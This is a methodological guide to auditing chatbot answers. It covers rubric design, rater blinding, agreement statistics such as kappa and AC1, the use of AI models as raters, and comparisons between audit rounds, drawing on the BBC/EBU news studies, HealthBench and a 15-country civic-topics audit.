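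A few questions can also disprove a claim that something never happens. If a company says its chatbot always gives the correct date for Election Day, one wrong answer disproves the claim. In the ISD study, Meta's chatbot gave the date as 4 November 2026 in two answers, which is one day after the actual date.

Small audits can even put a useful lower limit on a high failure rate. For Gemini's 4 misleading answers out of 11, the most cautious interval in the table starts at 11%. If the 11 searches are typical of what people ask about this injury, a claim that Gemini misleads them only 1% of the time would be very hard to believe. The wrist-injury team could therefore defend a statement like this:

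> On 3 August 2026, we entered 11 common searches about a wrist injury into Gemini's public website, once each. Four of the answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement. Eleven questions are too few to give a precise failure rate or to rank Gemini against the other chatbots we tested.

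## Getting experts to rate answers consistently

An audit's margin of error accounts for chance in the questions and answers, but usually not for inconsistency among the raters, which can matter just as much. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three doctors looked for factual errors in the same 70 ChatGPT answers about medicines. One found errors in 33% of the answers, another in 46% and the third in 56%, so a team with only one of these doctors could have published any of the three figures. The model, GPT-3.5, is long out of date, but audits of newer models still face this problem.

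### Writing the rubric

A rubric is the written criteria and score levels that raters use to judge an answer. Krichevsky and colleagues asked doctors whether an answer contained "any factually wrong information", but the doctors' comments showed that they sometimes counted missing information as an error. This may explain why they also found errors in 6–17% of answers written by physicians. A rubric should therefore define which omissions count as errors.

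One way to help experts rate answers consistently is to list what a complete answer must contain. De la Fuente and colleagues did this for the ISD election study before anyone coded an answer. An answer counted as incomplete if its core was right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have their ballot rejected.

In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test to 300 answers about painful nerve damage from diabetes. They counted an answer as unsafe only if it could plausibly cause harm in a specific way, such as by delaying care. Vague or overconfident wording alone wasn't enough. Raters are more consistent when they judge what would happen to someone who followed an answer than when they judge its general quality.

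Each score level also needs an anchor, an example that shows what earns that score. For the question "My feet are numb from diabetes. Should I soak them in warm water?", the anchors might be:

| Score | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not problematic | Safe to follow, with the essential warning | "Don't soak them. You may not feel a burn." |
| Somewhat problematic | Safe to follow, but the essential warning is missing | "It's better not to, because soaking dries the skin." |
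| Highly problematic | Following it could plausibly cause injury | "Yes, a warm soak every evening helps circulation." |

Raters tend to disagree most about the middle levels of a scale. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people used a five-level scale to grade how a language model had revised its answers, and they agreed on only 68% of them. They couldn't reliably tell a partial correction from an unchanged or worsened answer, so the study based its main figures on two levels instead. In *Autorubric* (2026), an AI model and a human graded chemistry answers. They agreed well on a question about spotting errors, but on a criterion for partial credit they agreed less often than chance would predict.

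Rating answers only as pass or fail loses useful detail, such as whether an answer was outdated or invented. A team can have raters record that detail but still base its main result on pass or fail, with the dividing line fixed before rating starts.

Raters should also score each quality separately. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people who graded students' written answers disagreed on most individual criteria but agreed more on the total. Differences can cancel out in a total, so two raters may both give an answer 14 out of 20 for opposite reasons.

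Some evidence suggests that examples help. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) changed the rubrics that AI models used to grade essays. Adding representative examples and context generally brought the models' scores closer to people's, while making the rubrics more complex tended to reduce agreement. The gains varied. On one measure of essay quality, GPT-4o's correlation with human scores rose from 0.47 to 0.55, while a Llama model's didn't improve. The human raters kept their original rubrics, so the study is only indirect evidence about how to instruct people.

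### Hiding which chatbot wrote the answer

A rater who expects one chatbot to be better may score it more generously. The team should replace the chatbots' names with codes, remove logos and phrases that identify the company, and shuffle the answers. Whoever typed the questions shouldn't rate the answers, because they have seen which chatbot wrote each answer.

Blinding like this is often incomplete. *Evaluating search-enabled large language model interfaces for mpox public health consultation* used coded labels, but warned that raters might still recognise a chatbot from its style or the way it presented sources. Krichevsky and colleagues removed telltale phrases from the answers, yet all three doctors could tell ChatGPT's answers from those written by physicians at least 98.6% of the time. ChatGPT's answers were more than twice as long, which probably helped. Telling one chatbot from another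 should be harder, but a team can check by asking raters to guess which chatbot wrote each answer after they have finished rating. With four chatbots, the blinding has partly failed if much more than 25% of the guesses are right.

Many teams don't report blinding. Of the 24 studies that Song, Makhdzir and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes*, only six reported full blinding and ten gave a figure for agreement between raters.

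### Training raters and rating twice

Raters should practise on 20 to 30 answers that won't count in the audit. They score the answers independently, compare results and add examples to the rubric wherever they interpreted it differently. The team then locks the rubric. Gu and colleagues piloted with 25 answers and locked their reference framework on 17 July 2026, the day before formal scoring began. If a team changes the rubric later, it needs to check the answers it has already scored.

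In the main round, at least two people should rate each answer without seeing each other's scores. At ten minutes per answer, two ratings of 250 answers take about 83 hours. A team that doesn't have that much time can have a second person rate 50 randomly chosen answers, which adds about eight hours. The sample must include answers that the first rater passed, because otherwise the team can't learn how many failures that rater missed.

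Each rater should also see answers from every chatbot and, where their expertise allows, every subject. Otherwise a strict rater can make one chatbot or subject look worse than it is.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two raters each pass or fail the same 100 answers:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 90 | 4 |
| **A fails** | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92% of the answers. But two people who passed nearly everything without reading it would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

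> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here each rater passes 94% of answers and fails 6%. If they did so at random, both would pass 0.94 × 0.94 of the answers (88.4%) and both would fail 0.06 × 0.06 (0.4%), so chance agreement is about 88.7%. The raters actually agree on 92% of answers, which gives a kappa of (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or 0.29.

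Kappa is low mainly because failures are rare. If the raters had both passed 46 answers, both failed 46 and disagreed on the other 8, with each rater passing 4 of them, they would still have agreed on 92%, but kappa would be 0.84. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical test of language models, calls this the "Kappa Paradox" and uses Gwet's AC1 instead.

AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. *MedRealMM* (2026), another medical test, gives the estimate for pass-or-fail ratings as 2 × π × (1 − π), where π is the average share of passes. In the example this is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06, or 11.3%, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) ÷ (1 − 0.113), or 0.91. The reasoning is that raters guess only on hard cases, which are probably few when nearly every answer passes.

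Reporting only the 0.91 would make the raters seem more consistent than they were. Each rater failed six answers, but they agreed on only two of them. Both would report a 6% failure rate despite mostly disagreeing about which answers were bad. Kappa partly reflects this disagreement, but with so few failures its 95% interval is very wide, from about −0.07 to 0.65.

The team should publish the four counts in the table, because readers can calculate any measure of agreement from them. It should also report the percentage agreement, kappa, AC1 and the share of the answers each rater failed that the other also failed. All of these should use the scores given before any discussion, as in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, because raters who talk until they agree will always seem consistent.

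Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, but Ghanem, Rouhi and colleagues (2024) reported it for three in *Dr. Google to Dr. ChatGPT* without explaining how they had combined the three. For three or more raters, a team can use Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. On a 1-to-5 scale, the team should use a weighted measure, which treats a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5. If most scores are near the top of the scale, weighted kappa and alpha can be low even when raters gave nearly identical scores. *ChemExplain* (2026) therefore uses AC2, the weighted version of AC1.

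### Settling disputes

Once the team has saved the independent scores, the raters can discuss the answers they scored differently. Each should point to the words in the answer and the line in the rubric that led to their score. This usually settles the disagreement if one of them missed a sentence. If they still disagree, a third expert who hasn't seen the earlier scores can decide.

If the discussion reveals a gap in the rubric, the team should fix the rubric and recheck every answer the change affects, including those the raters had agreed on.

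Reviewing only the most surprising scores can bias a result. In the ISD study, analysts rechecked the 25 state-and-question pairs with the largest differences between English and Spanish scores. This can catch mistakes that exaggerated the language gap but will miss mistakes that hid it. Correcting only the first kind will shrink the measured gap even if the chatbots treat the two languages as unequally as before. The ISD analysts also independently reviewed a sample of 300 answers, which is a better check, but the study's methods section doesn't report how often they agreed.

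### How rater errors change the failure rate

Raters can miss bad answers and can also fail good ones. The failure rate an audit reports depends on both errors:

> reported rate = true rate × share of bad answers caught + (1 − true rate) × share of good answers wrongly failed

Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers are bad, and raters fail 85% of the bad answers but also 10% of the good ones. The audit reports a failure rate of 25% (0.20 × 85% + 0.80 × 10%). If better training leads the raters to fail only 5% of the good answers, the next audit reports 21%. The chatbot seems to have improved by four percentage points, although it hasn't changed.

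Failing good answers by mistake matters most when bad answers are rare. If only 2% of answers are bad, the original raters report 11.5% as bad, and about 85% of the answers they fail are good. These errors also make chatbots look more alike. Two chatbots with true failure rates of 10% and 30% would have reported rates of 17.5% and 32.5%, which shrinks the gap from 20 points to 15.

Having two raters doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the result depends on how the team combines their scores. If both raters are as accurate as in the first example and make their mistakes independently, the reported rates are:

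| Rule for failing an answer | Reported rate (true rate 20%) |
|---|---|
| Both raters must fail it | 15% |
| Either rater fails it | 35% |
| A third, equally accurate rater decides the disputes | 21% |

A team that chose the rule after seeing the scores could therefore more than double its headline figure. The third option is the most accurate here, but it would be less accurate if all three raters overlooked the same things.

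If the team knows its raters' error rates, it can reverse the calculation:

> true rate = (reported rate − share of good answers wrongly failed) ÷ (share of bad answers caught − share of good answers wrongly failed)

For the first example, this gives (0.25 − 0.10) ÷ (0.85 − 0.10), or 20%. To estimate the error rates, the team can mix in answers whose quality a separate panel has already settled. But if raters catch 17 of 20 known bad answers, the true share they catch could be from about 64% to 95%, so the corrected figure needs a wider margin of error. The team can also keep old answers for later raters to rescore, which helps when comparing two audits.

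### The 15-country study

Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) ran a large expert audit for the Media and Journalism Research Center, reported in *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*. They tested the free versions of eight chatbots in 2025 on two topics in each of 15 countries, such as the caste system in India and the National Health Service in the United Kingdom. The centre finalised the report on 12 February 2026, according to its *Integrity and Verification Note* (2026).

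For each of the 30 country-topic pairs, one group of experts wrote or checked a short baseline text. Different experts then used it for orientation while scoring the chatbots' paragraphs from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factuality, balance and tone. Keeping the groups separate is a strength, because nobody scored a chatbot against their own writing. The rubric also described each score.

Grok had the highest overall average (4.59), followed by Gemini (4.35), ChatGPT (4.10) and Perplexity (4.03). DeepSeek averaged 3.78 and Meta AI 3.63. But the study's online report doesn't include figures on how closely the evaluators agreed or mention hiding the chatbots' names. The evaluators entered the prompts themselves, so they probably knew which chatbot they were scoring.

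The gap of 0.24 between Grok and Gemini equals about one extra point on one of the four scales for each topic. Whether it could be due to chance depends on how much the difference between the two chatbots varied across the 30 pairs. If the standard deviation of that difference was 0.6, the margin of error on the average difference would be 0.21, slightly less than the gap. If it was 0.8, the margin would be 0.29, which is larger than the gap. Even a gap too large to be due to chance could come from evaluators who expected more from Grok, because a consistent preference doesn't average out.

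Evaluator bias is much less likely to explain Grok's lead of 0.96 over Meta AI, since the evaluators would have had to favour Grok by nearly a full point on every scale. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that Grok's answers suited these experts better than Meta AI's, but not that Grok was better than Gemini.

The country averages suggest that each chatbot probably received only one score per topic on each scale in each country. Allowing for rounding, every country average in the report for an individual scale is a whole number of sixteenths. For example, the United Kingdom's 4.69 for neutrality is 75/16, and Peru's 3.38 for balance is 54/16. Averaging one whole-number score for each of the eight chatbots on each of the two topics would produce this pattern. If two evaluators had scored each chatbot and topic separately and the team had averaged their scores, about half of the country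 averages should have fallen between sixteenths. The evaluators used hundreds of prompts per topic, but there may have been no second set of scores from which to calculate agreement.

Comparisons between countries are even weaker. The United Kingdom scored 4.69 for neutrality and Indonesia 3.75. Dragomir and colleagues plausibly link such differences to how much information is available about each country, especially in English. But the evaluators were regional or subject experts, so different people presumably scored different countries. A stricter evaluator or a harder topic for Indonesia, such as the conflict in West Papua, would produce the same pattern.

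The study could have distinguished the effect of the rater from the effect of the country by having every evaluator also score the same 20 answers in English. If Indonesia's evaluator scored these half a point lower than the United Kingdom's, about half of the 0.94-point gap would probably be due to the raters.

The Tiller audit has a similar weakness, because a different pair of experts rated each subject. Chatbots did best on vaccines and worst on nutrition, but this could be partly because the nutrition experts were stricter.

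### Physician agreement in HealthBench

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, has a much larger set of expert ratings. Physicians judged whether chatbots' answers in medical conversations met specific written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, each of which was one answer judged on one criterion.

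Physicians in HealthBench disagreed on only 22.5% of cases, although summaries usually say they agreed with one another 55–75% of the time. The 55–75% figures are probably macro F1 scores. Macro F1 measures agreement on "met" and "not met" separately and averages the two, so it falls when raters disagree about the rarer verdict. Physicians judged 77% of criteria met, and with that imbalance, agreement on 77.5% of cases corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.36.

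Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to some physicians being more lenient than others. Even so, a physician's pass rate typically differed from the average by about 7 percentage points, and rating more answers doesn't remove this difference. If one physician rated all the answers for one country and another rated all the answers for a second, the two countries' pass rates could easily differ by 9 points even if the chatbots did equally well in both.

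Physicians disagreed about twice as often when a conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded (28.0% of cases) as when nothing was uncertain (13.2%). Genuine medical uncertainty made almost no difference (13.4%). If a question doesn't specify whether the patient is pregnant, for example, one rater may assume she is and another that she isn't. Auditors can avoid some disputes by giving raters such details, or by stating in the rubric what to assume. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so these steps won't prevent most disputes.

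### Separating mistakes from real disagreement

When two experts give different scores, one may have made a mistake, or they may hold different professional opinions. HealthBench's data can't separate these two explanations because no physician rated the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw the same borderline samples again repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time. Much of the disagreement between experts may therefore arise because individual experts are inconsistent.

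A team can measure how much raters' disagreement comes from inconsistency by giving them some of the same answers again a few weeks later, in a new order. Suppose raters contradict their own earlier scores on 12% of answers and contradict each other on 20%. If they don't remember their first scores, inconsistency accounts for about 12 of the 20 points, and the other 8 come from lasting differences in how they judge. More training or another rater can reduce the effect of inconsistency, but if the lasting differences are differences of professional opinion, training raters to agree would only conceal them.

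*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found that when three examiners graded 15 answers to Thailand's bar exam, much of their disagreement came from three answers involving a point the regulations do not cover. Without those three answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the examiners, close to the 0.79 for three AI models grading the same answers.

When experts really disagree, the audit should report the result under each view, because this tells readers more than a compromise figure would. In the ChatGPT Health study, for example, doctors disagreed about the asthma patient. The failure rate for emergencies is 52% by the original panel's standard but 8% (5 of 64) if the asthma answers are counted as acceptable.

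### AI models as raters

AI models can rate answers much faster and more cheaply than experts. For *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Han and Kim had five models make 129,770 judgements about summaries, medical answers and conversations. This took just under 24 hours, and the main evaluation cost $237. At one minute per judgement, one person would have needed more than a year of full-time work.

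An AI rater can also be very consistent with itself. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 applied a rubric to the same answers about computer code five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of items. Not every model is this consistent. Han and Kim found almost no disagreement between repeated runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, but a disagreement rate of about 25% for GPT-6 Luna on the summaries.

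Agreement between AI raters doesn't show that they are right. Han and Kim identified the parts of a rubric on which their five models disagreed most and had another model rewrite those parts. On the summaries, Krippendorff's alpha between the models rose by 0.07, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On HealthBench, the rewrite improved neither kind of agreement. A team that clarified its rubric until several AI raters agreed could therefore become more confident in ratings that were no more accurate.

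In HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, with a macro F1 of 0.709. But an AI rater can match experts on average and still favour certain answers. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) lists known biases towards long answers, answers with formatting such as bullet points, and answers from models of the same family. A team should remove the formatting and avoid using a model to rate its own company's chatbot. It should also compare the AI rater with experts separately for each chatbot, because a rater that is stricter with one chatbot can produce the wrong ranking.

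Technical faults can also look like findings. In Ballı's study, one AI rater appeared to be 32 points worse at picking the correct answer in Turkish than in English. The gap came from a setting meant for one-letter verdicts, which had also cut many of the Turkish test answers to a few words. The gap persisted when the number of Turkish items rose from 50 to 500, and statistical checks did not reveal the fault. Ballı discovered it only by reading the answers, and recommends reading 15 to 20 items in each condition before calculating anything. An auditor should also check the exact text the AI rater received.

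AI raters are safest when used alongside experts. Suppose an AI model rates a chatbot's answers to 1,000 different questions and fails 30% of them. Experts then rate a random sample of 200 answers without seeing the AI's scores. In that sample, the AI failed 60 answers (30%) and the experts failed 48 (24%), so the AI's failure rate was six points too high. Subtracting six points from the AI's overall rate gives a corrected estimate of 24%.

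The AI's ratings of 1,000 answers add only a little precision. If the experts failed 44 of the 60 answers the AI failed, plus four others, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, compared with 6 for the experts' 200 ratings alone. The AI is more useful for pointing experts to rare failures.

An AI rater can also change if its provider updates the model behind an alias. The new version might wrongly fail 5% of good answers instead of 10%, which would lower the audit's result from 25% to 21%, as in the earlier example. The team should use a dated version and record it with the full prompt and settings. Ballı used two aliases but recorded which version each pointed to and noted that neither changed during the study.

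Providers retire dated versions too, so the team should keep the answers that experts have rated. Before an old AI rater is retired, the team can run it and its replacement on those answers to measure how much the switch alone changes the failure rate. If the team expects to repeat the audit for years, it could use an open model and keep its own copy.

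## Comparing one audit with another, and what to publish

When a repeated audit finds a lower failure rate, the chatbots may have improved, but the drop could also be due to chance or to different questions, settings or raters. The BBC ran into this problem when it repeated its audit of news answers after six months.

### Two rounds at the BBC

In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists rated how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered 100 questions about the news, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. A second round was part of a much larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages.

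Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the broadcasters asked the free versions of the same four chatbots 30 core questions based on real searches. Some broadcasters added questions about their own countries. In all, 271 journalists rated about 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding a point of view that the source doesn't contain). An accuracy problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Forty-five percent of the answers to core questions had at least one significant issue of some kind.

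The quality checks were more thorough than in most expert audits. The organisers hid the chatbots' names and gave the journalists written and video briefings, with examples of minor and significant issues. They also told them to judge each answer by the facts on the day the chatbot gave it. Each broadcaster's project team then checked that every significant issue had clear evidence and the right classification, and a central team checked the data again. These checks could remove false alarms, but they were less likely to find serious errors that a journalist had rated as minor. The study's methodology appendix gives no figure for how often two journalists agreed.

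The BBC was the only broadcaster with two rounds of data. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% of 362 in the first round to 37% of 237 in the second. In the study's foreword, BBC and EBU executives present this as an improvement. But according to the detailed findings, there were "small differences in methodology and definition of key statistics", and the comparison gives only "a sense of the overall direction of travel for assistant performance".

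### What could explain the 14-point drop

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of 6 to 22 points. But each question went to four chatbots, so the answers are clustered. With a correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same question, the interval widens to about 3 to 25 points.

The questions changed, which may have exaggerated the improvement. Coordinating so many broadcasters meant choosing the questions further in advance, so fewer were about stories that were still developing when the chatbots answered. The EBU notes that chatbots are known to struggle with such stories.

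The wider study suggests how much the choice of questions can matter. Leaving out sourcing problems, an average of 44% of answers to the six hardest core questions had significant issues, compared with 15% for the six easiest. The hardest included the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, and the easiest included the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. If the BBC had replaced hard questions with easy ones for a quarter of its set, its rate of significant issues would have fallen by about 7 points with no change in the chatbots. That is a rather extreme case. About half of the BBC's second-round answers were to questions it had added itself, which may have been more topical.

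The switch from paid to free plans probably had the opposite effect. The first round used ChatGPT Enterprise, Copilot Pro and Perplexity Pro, and the second used the free version of each. Free users often get weaker models, so the switch may have hidden some improvement. The BBC also has no earlier figures for the free versions of these three chatbots, so it can't show that they got better.

The version records don't help much. For the first round, the models behind Copilot and Gemini are "not specified", and Perplexity's is "default". ChatGPT is labelled GPT-4o in both rounds, but OpenAI updated the model behind that label several times in between.

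The rating also changed, from seven criteria in the first round to five in the second, and an answer has more chances to fail when there are more criteria. The EBU compared only measures that were in both rounds, yet 51% is also the overall figure The Decoder gave for the original study. Either the dropped criteria were rarely an answer's only significant problem, or nobody recalculated the total without them.

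According to Press Gazette, the first-round raters were BBC journalists who specialised in the relevant topics. The second-round raters may have been stricter or more lenient. The second round's checks could also have lowered its rate. If the checks overturned one in ten significant ratings, they would have cut the rate from 41% to 37%, which would account for 4 of the 14 points if the first round had no similar checks.

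The best evidence of a real improvement comes from Gemini, the only chatbot the BBC did not test on a paid plan in the first round. The share of its answers with significant context problems fell from 36% to 5%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%. Both drops are larger than their margins of error, which are roughly 11 and 15 points, based on at most 88 rated answers in the first round and about 60 in the second.

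Easier questions or more lenient raters should have helped the other chatbots too, but Copilot and Perplexity had about as many problems with context as before, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy. The switch to free plans could have cancelled out some improvement in those three, but it is unlikely to explain a difference as large as Gemini's on context.

In the first round, 25 BBC answers, mostly from Gemini, had no direct link to a source. In the second round, only one answer lacked a direct link. Raters needed almost no judgement to check this, so the two rounds are good evidence that Gemini improved in some ways. They don't show that chatbots in general improved by 14 points.

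### Why 45% is a poor baseline

The EBU warns that the first round's 51% and the wider study's 45% aren't directly comparable. The 45% combines 23 sets of ratings, with rates ranging from 26% to 67%. With about 120 answers in each set, chance alone would typically produce a range of about 36% to 54%. The rest of the spread must come from differences between languages, news sources or raters, so another group of broadcasters could have produced quite a different average.

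The average also depends heavily on one chatbot. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, and the other three averaged 34%. An audit with the same questions and raters but without Gemini could have reported 34% instead of 45%.

Even Gemini's figure may partly reflect how the broadcasters worded their questions. They began each one with an instruction to use their own reporting, such as "Use NPR sources where possible." Gemini often named the broadcaster as its source without linking to any of the broadcaster's articles. The EBU suspects that the instruction caused this. If so, an audit without the instruction would probably have found fewer sourcing problems. It is therefore safest to compare audits on one chatbot and one criterion at a time, and only when their questions were worded similarly.

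When the study came out, the EBU (2025) said it was "seeking options" to continue the research on a rolling basis. An EBU appeal from July 2026 still used the October 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), so there had probably been no new round by then.

### Designing rounds that can be compared

A team that expects to repeat its audit should combine new questions with anchor questions, which stay identical in every round. Comparing answers to the anchor questions shows how they have changed. The new questions keep the audit up to date, and the team should choose them by the same procedure each time, with the same number from each subject.

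News questions make poor anchors if they depend on a developing story. A question about an earthquake's death toll is much harder while the count is still rising than a year later. A news team can use more stable questions as anchors, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?", and replace the fast-moving ones with new questions of the same type. For example, each audit might include ten questions about stories less than two days old.

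The team should also mix some old answers into the new rating round, without telling the raters which are which. This shows whether the raters have become stricter or more lenient. The EBU marked each answer with its date so that journalists could judge it fairly, but a date also reveals which round an answer came from. The team can avoid this by reusing only old answers to anchors whose correct answer hasn't changed, and removing the dates from all answers to those anchors, old and new.

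Suppose a team asks one chatbot 100 questions in each round, 50 of them anchors. In the first round, raters fail 50% of the answers, both for the anchors and for the rest. The second round gives these results:

| Answers rated in the second round | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Old answers to the anchors | 44% |
| New answers to the anchors | 36% |
| Answers to fresh questions | 30% |

The new answers have an overall failure rate of 33%, so a simple comparison shows a drop of 17 points. Six of those points come from more lenient grading, because the raters failed 50% of the old anchor answers the first time and only 44% the second. Another 8 points come from better answers to the same questions, judged by the same raters. The other 3 points come from the fresh questions, on which the chatbot did better than on the anchors, most likely because they were easier.

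With 50 anchors, an 8-point difference is only four answers, which could easily be chance. If the ratings of old and new answers to the same question correlate at 0.5, the team would need about 100 anchors to reliably detect a 14-point change in one chatbot.

The subscription plan, country, search setting and wording should stay the same in both rounds. If the team has to change one of these, it should run the old and new settings side by side for one round. In June 2025, for example, the BBC could have put 30 questions to the paid versions of the three chatbots as well as the free ones. That would have shown how much the change of subscription plan mattered, and would have added 90 answers, or about 15 hours of work at ten minutes each.

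Retesting a date-stamped version from the first round alongside the current one also helps, if the provider still offers it. Any change in the old version's failure rate must come from the questions, the raters, the search results or chance. The BBC could have tried this with ChatGPT, since a version of GPT-4o dated November 2024 was still available through the API in spring 2026. The BBC had no record of which model Copilot was using, so it could not have retested that model.

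### When the questions become public

Anchor questions can become misleading after a team publishes them, because the company can correct the chatbot's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying weakness. It may only need to add a line to the chatbot's hidden instructions.

The answers can also improve without deliberate patching. News reports about an audit put the correct answers on web pages, which chatbots can find when they search. Those pages may also enter later models' training data. Either way, a later version's score on the anchors overstates how well it answers other questions.

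Full Fact published the 22 questions from its daily tests with its own benchmark answers, and plans more reports over the next year. If those reports reuse the questions, any improvement they show may be partly due to the first report.

Companies are supposed to learn from audits, so not every correction is a problem. The EBU released a toolkit with its study that lists common types of error, such as made-up links and an over-confident tone. If a company stops its chatbot from making up links in general, all its users benefit. But the failure rate on the published questions would fall both after a general improvement like this and after a patch that fixed only the answers to those questions, so auditors can't tell the two apart from those questions alone.

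Auditors can tell the difference by withholding some of the anchors. Suppose a team writes 100 anchors and asks them all in the first round. It then publishes a random 50 and keeps the other 50 secret. In the second round it asks all 100 again:

| | First round | Second round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published anchors | 50% | 20% | −30 points |
| Withheld anchors | 48% | 40% | −8 points |

The team split the questions between the two sets at random, so a general improvement should help both sets about equally. Publication is therefore the likely cause of the extra 22-point drop in the published set, and the withheld set's 40% is the better estimate of how the chatbot does on other questions of this kind. With a correlation of 0.5 between rounds, the margin of error on the 22 points is about 19 points, so sets of this size can detect only a large effect.

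The company receives withheld questions as soon as auditors ask them, so the questions are not completely secret. Some apps use conversations for training unless the user opts out, so auditors should opt out where they can. They should never paste the answer key into the chatbot and should avoid using an AI rater from the same company, since the rater usually needs the key. It also helps to replace part of the withheld set in every round and publish the questions auditors no longer need.

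Before the first round, the team can publish a content hash of the file of withheld questions. When it eventually releases the file, anyone can use the hash to check that the team didn't swap in questions that give a more convenient result. The file should include a line of random characters, because otherwise someone could guess its contents and use the hash to confirm the guess.

### What to publish

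Another team can make these comparisons only if the first team publishes enough material. A full record includes:

- the exact wording of every question, with the dated answer key
- the full text of every answer and the time the chatbot gave it
- the version log and all the settings
- the sources that each answer cited, with links to archived copies
- the rubric and the instructions to raters
- every rater's score for every answer, before and after discussion
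- the code or spreadsheet that produced the figures

A simple format is a spreadsheet with one row for each rating, and codes that identify the question, the answer and the rater.

The EBU published part of such a record, including how many times each chatbot received each rating. Gemini was by far the worst chatbot overall in the headline figures, but these counts show that it had the fewest significant issues on the general question about factual accuracy, with 94 in 675 answers (14%). ChatGPT had the most, with 135 in 678 (20%). Gemini lost this advantage when the study also counted errors in direct quotes.

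However, the report includes only selected answers and doesn't break the ratings down by journalist. An outsider therefore can't use it to re-rate all the answers or work out how much of the gap between broadcasters came from stricter raters.

Two existing reporting standards cover much of this record. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for describing the context of an audit: who the auditors were, how they were chosen and paid, what access and resources they had, what they tested and how, and who reviewed the work. Auditors should also explain their choices, assumptions and limitations.

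*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a more technical checklist of 28 criteria. It is meant for AI companies' own reports on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but most of it would suit a chatbot audit too.

| Part of the record | Audit Cards | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Scope and purpose of the test | Number of questions and at least one example |
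| Answers | Not a separate item | At least one example |
| System tested | Type of access, with or without safeguards | Versions tested, active safeguards and prompting methods |
| Raters | Auditors' expertise, background and funding | Number, qualifications, recruitment, blinding and agreement |
| Individual ratings | Not a separate item | Summary of agreement |
| When the result dates | Conditions that would make it obsolete, and any plan to repeat it | Predictions about performance in the near future |

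A team could meet either standard without publishing enough for someone else to rate its answers again, but the standards are still useful for spotting gaps. In STREAM, a report earns one point, half a point or none for each criterion, and information in another document doesn't count. Outsiders can score reports, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) did for three model reports. But McCaslin and colleagues stress that they assess only the reporting, so a badly designed audit could still get full marks.

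The most useful idea in Audit Cards may be the obsolescence criterion, a statement of what would make the result out of date. Staufer and colleagues found no such statement in the 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems they examined. For a chatbot audit, the criterion could be a new default model, a clear shift in the probe answers or a change in the answer key.

The EBU study shows why such a statement would help. The free version of ChatGPT used GPT-4o when the broadcasters tested it, but its default was GPT-5 by 16 October 2025, shortly before the report came out. If the EBU had stated that a new default model would outdate its results, the ChatGPT results would have been obsolete on the day of publication. The EBU did list the default models on both dates, so readers could see the change.

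A record can also include warnings against unsuitable comparisons. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that has processed 101,843 benchmark results for 5,816 models. One of its signals covers whether scores are comparable, and another whether others could reproduce them. An auditor can do something similar by hand, for example by noting beside the BBC's 37% that the first round used different questions and mostly paid plans.

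### What to leave out

The team can replace the raters' names with codes to protect their privacy. In a small field, a rater's job and speciality may still identify them, so the team can describe the qualifications of the group as a whole. It should also remove its own account details and exact internet addresses. Questions from real patients or voters may contain personal information that needs rewriting, and a chatbot may name a private person in its answer and perhaps make a false claim about them.

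If the team withholds a question, it also has to withhold the answers, because an answer usually gives away the question. It can still publish the number of withheld questions, their subjects, how it chose them, and every rating, labeled with a question code. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent party, who then confirms in the report that they have seen them. For a small audit, that party could be a team at another university that checks the ratings against the withheld answers. The report should also give a date by which the questions will become public.

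Some answers, such as instructions for self-harm, could be dangerous to publish in full. The team can black out the harmful details and leave enough of the answer for readers to understand the rating. If copyright prevents the team from sharing saved web pages, it can publish the pages' addresses and links to a public archive.

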